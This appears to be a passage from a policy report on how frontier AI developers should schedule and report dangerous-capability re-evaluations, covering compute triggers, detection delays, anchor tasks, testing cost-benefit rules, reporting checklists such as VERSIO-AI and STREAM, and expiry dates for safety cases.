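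California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. These summaries cover only what the developer has assessed, so the quarterly deadline does not guarantee new tests each quarter. Williams and Freund consider the content of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with these summaries and with the reports under the EU's Code.

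California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Officials then learn quickly that an old estimate may have been wrong, but someone still has to test the model again to find out.

### How often a fourfold trigger goes off

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add another threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the time to a fourfold increase is

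12 × ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 6.1 months.

Anthropic's two 2024 triggers would therefore require a new measurement at about the same time. This timing depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, for which estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a fourfold increase | Time to use up a sixfold buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
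| 6-fold | 30-fold | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 16-fold | 80-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 2.9 months | 3.8 months |

At the higher rates, the compute trigger would go off well before six months had passed, so a developer using both would need a full test three or four times a year. The table also shows that relying on the calendar alone is risky, because 16-fold progress in algorithms would use up a sixfold buffer within six months.

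Stein-Perlman quotes an estimate Anthropic made in 2024. Anthropic multiplied 4.2-fold growth in compute by 2.8-fold progress in algorithms and 3-fold progress after training, for a total of about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost exactly six months. The 3-fold figure was an informal guess, and Stein-Perlman thought it might be too high.

These are averages for a field in which compute grows fairly smoothly, but a single developer's progress comes in steps. The developer may train nothing larger for eight months, then start a run with ten times the compute, which would reach the fourfold mark partway through. This is why the 2023 rule included tests during training.

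### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

A calendar trigger guarantees a test but leaves a gap before it. Suppose a developer tests every T months, takes r months to report, and a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any time. On average, the crossing happens halfway between two tests, so the average delay before anyone reports it is

T/2 + r.

If tests happen every six months (T) and results take one month to report (r), the average delay is four months and the longest, T + r, is seven. If AI systems' time horizons double every four months, as they have recently, they double once during the average delay.

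| Time between tests | Average delay | Growth in time horizon meanwhile | Longest delay | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 1.5-fold | 4 months | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2-fold | 7 months | 3.4-fold |
| 12 months | 7 months | 3.4-fold | 13 months | 9.5-fold |

If the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month interval would allow fourfold growth on average and 11-fold growth at worst. An interval that was reasonable in 2024 can become too long even if the policy doesn't change.

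The longest delay also determines how large a safety margin a developer needs. If time horizons double every four months, a threshold must be at least 3.4 times a model's time horizon at one test for the model's successors to stay below it until the next result. For a 40-hour threshold, the model's time horizon would have to be under 12 hours. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, just under that limit, but its confidence interval extended to 40 hours, so the estimate could not support a six-month wait.

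The calculation assumes that a test always detects a crossing. If weak elicitation hides the ability, the delay continues until someone improves the test.

### Frequent light tests or rare thorough ones

Light tests miss more, but developers can repeat them sooner. Suppose a test has a probability p of detecting a model that has crossed the threshold, and each attempt is independent of the others. A developer then needs 1/p tests on average, and the average delay becomes

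T × (1/p − 1/2) + r.

Here are three invented examples.

| Testing plan | Chance of detection per test | Time to report | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test every six months | 95% | 1 month | 4.3 months |
| Light test every month | 50% | 1 week | 1.7 months |
| Light test every month | 20% | 1 week | 4.7 months |

A monthly test that misses half of all dangerous models would still give a warning much sooner than a thorough test run twice a year. Even a monthly test that misses four in five would be nearly as fast as the thorough one.

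The weak point is the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. If a light test misses an ability because it gives the model no tools, it will probably miss that ability again next month for the same reason. Repetition reduces errors due to chance but not errors built into the test. For example, quick written tests could hardly establish whether novices can do the laboratory work, however many were run.

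Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 tests a year have a 46% chance of producing at least one, compared with 10% for two tests. This would be a serious problem if each alarm stopped a release, but less so if each alarm only led to a better test.

Using light tests to decide when to run thorough ones is therefore better than choosing between them. In the second example, adding a month for a thorough follow-up would raise the average delay to about 2.7 months, still well below 4.3 months. A developer should also keep a fixed date for the thorough test, in case the light tests consistently miss something.

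Anthropic's 2024 policy used a light test to decide when a thorough one was needed, but the light test measured whether a model was notably more capable in general, not whether it had become dangerous in a particular way. It could therefore miss a version fine-tuned for one skill. This structure also works badly once models pass most of the light tests, as Anthropic's now do in biology. Nearly every round of light tests then calls for a thorough one, and the developer must again wait for slow studies.

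### Triggers and release dates

Developers now release models more often than either kind of calendar trigger requires a new test. Between December 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about one every seven weeks. At that pace, a developer that ran full tests only every six months would release three or four models between tests. An evaluation by METR typically takes at least one to two weeks, so it can fit between releases, but the laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, not counting preparation and analysis, which is too long to fit.

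A developer could sensibly run automated tests and a short outside evaluation for each significant release, and slower human studies on a fixed schedule. The human studies would nearly always cover an older model, so the developer would need a margin to account for the models released since. If it could not justify that margin, it would have to keep the stronger safeguards in place until the next study, as OpenAI does when it carries a High classification forward.

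Release is also late for a first test, because a company may use a model internally for months beforehand. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different legal trigger on November 30, 2026. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Before training, there is no model to measure, so the assessment would rely on forecasts from earlier models and planned compute. The assessment before internal use could be a direct measurement, and it would close most of the gap left by waiting until release to test.

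Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before newly trained frontier models can help develop their successors, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). Qatar Day describes the wait as a way to slow the cycle in which AI systems help build better ones. Two weeks is long enough for automated tests and perhaps one quick outside evaluation, but the wait would trigger a new measurement only if Anthropic also required a satisfactory test result before the 14 days ended.

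## Checking and reporting an estimate that was not measured

People keep using old and inferred estimates when no policy or law requires a new test, or when a test would take too long. A few easy checks can show whether such an estimate is still usable, and a complete report lets others repeat them.

### Backtests without hindsight

To backtest a prediction method, a forecaster picks a past date, discards everything that became known later, makes a prediction and compares it with what happened. Repeating this for many dates shows how often the method fails.

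The hard part of checking an estimate is excluding later knowledge. METR's original seven-month doubling time, applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, predicts about 146 minutes for November, less than half of Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. The 113-day doubling time calculated earlier gives the right answer only because it was derived from those same two models.

Hindsight can also enter when a forecaster uses figures that METR corrected after the chosen date, or picks the curve that fits the results now serving as the test. If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may include the outcomes. The safest check is a prediction published in advance, such as METR's six-month ceiling for OpenAI's models.

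A perfect record is weak evidence if it is short. If a method has been right n times out of n, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. That is 26% after 10 correct predictions and 10% after 30. The real uncertainty is larger, because one change in training methods can spoil several predictions at once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that forecasters had no track records at all, and that AI might become dangerous before enough generations of models had appeared to build one. Forecasters now have short records, with errors in both directions.

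### Anchor tasks

Anchor tasks are a small, fixed set of tasks that a tester reruns on every version of a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends regression tests of this kind, with dated results that people can trace back to earlier versions.

The number of tasks limits how small a change the tester can detect. If two versions each succeed with probability p on n tasks, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of

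√(2p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 50%, this is 10 percentage points with 50 tasks and 3.2 points with 500.

| | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Difference needed to rule out chance (95% confidence) | 20 points | 6 points |
| True change that the test would detect four times in five | 28 points | 9 points |

This calculation treats the two runs as if they used different tasks. Because the tasks are the same, the tester can ignore those with the same result both times and count only gains and losses. If there is no real change, gains and losses are equally likely. With 50 tasks, the smallest convincing improvement is six gains and no losses, or 12 percentage points. When six results change, chance would make them all gains or all losses about 3% of the time. With 500 tasks, if 50 results change, 33 gains and 17 losses are enough, a net improvement of 3.2 percentage points.

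Neither set would reliably detect the 3-point gains that took a model past the threshold in the earlier example of small updates. After three updates the total gain is 9 points, which 500 tasks should detect but 50 could easily miss. So here too, a tester should compare each version with the last fully tested one.

Anchor tasks should be ones the old version sometimes fails, because a model that already solves 95% of them can improve by only 5 points. They should also stay private so that later models cannot learn the answers. Running them with the original setup shows whether the system has changed, and running them again with the best current tools shows whether people can now get more out of it. A clear gain is a reason for a fuller test, because anchor tasks cannot show how dangerous the change is.

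### Where to spot-check

A developer with many predicted scores can check only some of them. The most useful ones to check are those most likely to be on the wrong side of a threshold. That likelihood depends on how far the predicted score is from the threshold and how large the error is likely to be. These three predictions are invented, and the last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

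| Test | Predicted score | Threshold | Standard error | Chance the true score is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 8 points | 10.6% |
| B | 57% | 60% | 2 points | 6.7% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 5 points | 0.003% |

The developer should check test A first because its prediction is very uncertain, even though test B is nearest its threshold. It should also check a few randomly chosen predictions like C, because checking only doubtful cases won't show how often its confident predictions are wrong. Large errors are more common in practice than a bell curve would predict.

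Disagreement between two independent proxies is another reason to measure. Suppose one method predicts a score of 30% and another predicts 42%, each with a standard error of 4 points. The difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so a gap of at least 12 points would occur only about 3% of the time if both methods were sound. At least one of them is probably wrong, and averaging the predictions would hide that.

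Two versions of the same test can also give different results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer to choose. When SecureBio later asked for every correct answer, a harder task, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone who had used o1's result as an estimate for o3 because the models seemed equal would have missed the improvement.

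Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence than disagreement. Two predictions based on the same developer's published scores can agree and both be wrong.

### When a test is worth its cost

A developer should measure when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, L is the cost of acting on that error, and c is the cost of the test, including any delay.

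Suppose test A requires expert graders and costs $50,000, and wrongly releasing the model without safeguards would cost $2 million. If the probability of that error, p, is 10.6%, the expected loss from skipping the test is about $212,000, so the developer should run it. Even if the test would catch only half of such errors, it would save about $106,000 on average, which is still more than it costs. If it would catch all of them, it breaks even when p is 2.5%. With a standard error of 8 points, that corresponds to a predicted score of about 44%, and below that score the test costs more than it is expected to save.

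The rule is weakest when p comes from the proxy itself. A proxy that cannot register a new ability will give a low score and a low chance of error at the same time. Suppose it predicts 40% on test A. The calculated chance of being over the threshold is 0.62%, the expected loss is about $12,000, and the rule says not to test. But perhaps the model has a new feature, and there is a 10% chance that the old relationship between the proxy and the test no longer holds. If in that case the model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold, then

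p = 0.9 × 0.0062 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 3.6%,

and the expected loss rises to about $71,000, so the developer should test after all. The 10% and the 30% are judgements that no proxy can supply. They are still better than leaving the possibility out, which amounts to assuming that it is zero.

Skipping a test is harder to justify when the possible harm is very large. If an error could cost $10 billion and a test costs $1 million, the developer can skip the test only if the chance of that error is below 1 in 10,000. Showing a failure rate that low would take about 30,000 backtests with no failures. For harms this large, the developer has to run the test or keep the safeguards on.

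Barnett and Thiergart go further. They want regulation to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and have outside experts review them. One such assumption is that a model must pass the proxy task before it can do the dangerous one. A developer that could not justify its assumptions for a high-risk system would have to stop developing it. Disclosure is practical and would expose judgements like the 10% above. Requiring a halt is much more demanding, because they say nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions, particularly for AI systems that act autonomously. Whether to accept that requirement depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophic mistake is.

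### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Outsiders can run these checks only if they know how the estimate was produced. Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited how far published tests lag behind the best models, propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It is meant for ordinary tests of an existing model, which the reporting guidelines for clinical trials and diagnostic studies do not cover. Version 1.2 is still open for comment.

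| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | One product name can cover several models |
| 2. Provider and access method | The same model can perform differently through different hosts or apps |
| 3. Date or period of testing | It shows which better models existed, and whether the provider has since changed this one |
| 4. Tier within the model family, and why the researchers chose it | A failure by the cheap version is poor evidence about the expensive one |
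| 5. Whether the claim concerns the best AI, AI in ordinary use or one tier | A test of a small model cannot support a claim about the best AI |
| 6. What the model is compared with | A score means little without a human or another model beside it |
| 7. Reasoning mode on or off | A strong model can look weak with it off |
| 8. Reasoning effort or budget | Some models solve more when they can use more tokens |
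| 9. Tools and search | A model may fail only because it could not look something up |
| 10. Scaffold and number of turns | Changing the scaffold alone can move a score by several points |
| 11. Prompting strategy | Better instructions can bring out more ability |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | These show how far chance could have moved the score |
| 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence | A failure in one setup does not show that AI cannot do the task |

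Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full give a test date. The share is 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. While 71.9% describe their prompting, only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools state whether the model had access to them. Just 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclose every part of the setup that applied to their model.

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject any submission without items 1, 5 and, where it applies, 7, which would usually add about two sentences. Their separate specification requires items 1 and 3 instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two. There is a strong case for including the test date in the minimum, because readers cannot reconstruct it if it is missing, whereas they can often judge from the model's name whether a claim is too broad. When Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess the dates, the median gap to the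 best model was 3.8 points if they assumed a year between test and publication, and 14.8 points if they assumed no delay.

### What system cards disclose

Developers' system cards contain far more about safety tests than most papers do, but they also have gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, written with advice from 23 experts in government, companies and universities. Under STREAM, as under VERSIO-AI, a report should give the exact version, the setup, the number of runs and a human or other comparison. A STREAM report should also state which results would have changed the developer's conclusion and how the developer expects performance to develop. STREAM's summary checklist does not include the date of the test.

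Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from spring 2025. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which its conclusion about the model's abilities would be false. On the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. The best-documented test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of the 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

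All three assessors helped write STREAM, and they graded only three reports, all published before it existed. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. The missing account of elicitation matters most for old estimates, because without it readers can't tell whether newer methods would get more out of the model.

Developers have some good reasons not to report everything, since details of a weapons test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

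A more general objection is that people don't fill in checklists. *Evaluation Cards* notes that manual forms take effort, repeat work already done for system cards, and have not been widely adopted. It proposes software that collects data about test runs, benchmarks and models from existing sources. Such software could record versions, dates and token budgets, but not a developer's reasons for believing that one model's result applies to another.

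### From a vague claim to a complete one

Both checklists assume that someone ran the test. A report of an inferred estimate also needs to state how the estimate was inferred, the error range of that method, and the condition under which the estimate lapses. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* states that "existing models lack the capabilities" for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. The statement names no model or date, so its meaning changes with every new release.

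A developer might similarly write, "Our new model is below the biology threshold." Here is a complete version, with invented details:

> On 1 December 2026, we estimated that model B (checkpoint of 20 November, without refusal training) would score 40% on our expert-graded biology test, where the threshold is 60%. We did not run this test on model B. Instead, we ran 15 automated benchmarks on it between 24 and 28 November, with web search, our standard scaffold and 10 million tokens per task. We predicted the missing score from those results and from the scores of 30 earlier models. In backtests on the latest 20 of those models, using only older data each time, 18 predictions were within 13 points of the actual score, so our range is 27% to 53%. Model B has no new architecture or training method. This estimate expires on 1 February 2027, or earlier if we change the model or its tools, if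 anyone finds a better way to elicit the ability, or if the model's score on our 500 anchor tasks rises by 3 points.

This version is easier to criticise, which is an advantage. For example, a reader may reasonably want a wider range, because 18 successes in 20 backtests are compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%.

### Expiry dates and living safety cases

The lapse conditions in the example come from proposals for keeping safety cases up to date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

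*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that those industries maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. It recommends that AI developers do the same and define "re-evaluation triggers" and "validity boundaries" in advance, because without them even a good safety case "degrades silently". Re-evaluation triggers are events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in ability or new information about threats. Validity boundaries are the model versions, uses and levels of ability outside which the safety case no longer holds.

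A promise to update an estimate is not enough if the developer can decide later what would require an update. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's statement that it may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary. The reviewers welcome the statement but ask what would make an update necessary. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a stricter design, in which performance indicators are linked to particular claims and have alert levels, so a bad result shows which claim needs review.

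Event-based conditions work only if someone notices the event. An expiry date avoids that problem, but people may treat an estimate with a six-month life as equally sound throughout, although a better scaffold could overturn it in the first week. Using the same date for every claim would also discard good evidence, because a demonstration that a model can do something stays valid much longer than a claim that it cannot.

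A developer can reduce the false confidence by calculating the date from the margin instead of choosing a round number. In the example, suppose better tools and prompts add 2 points a month to what people can get from model B. Under the earlier costs, the test becomes worth running when the estimate reaches about 44%, a little over two months after it stood at 40%, so the date is 1 February. If the gains were 4 points a month, the estimate would last only about a month. Nobody may rely on the estimate after the calculated date, and the other conditions can make it lapse sooner. Once it lapses, the developer should assume the model may have the ability and apply the stronger safeguards until it has a new result.
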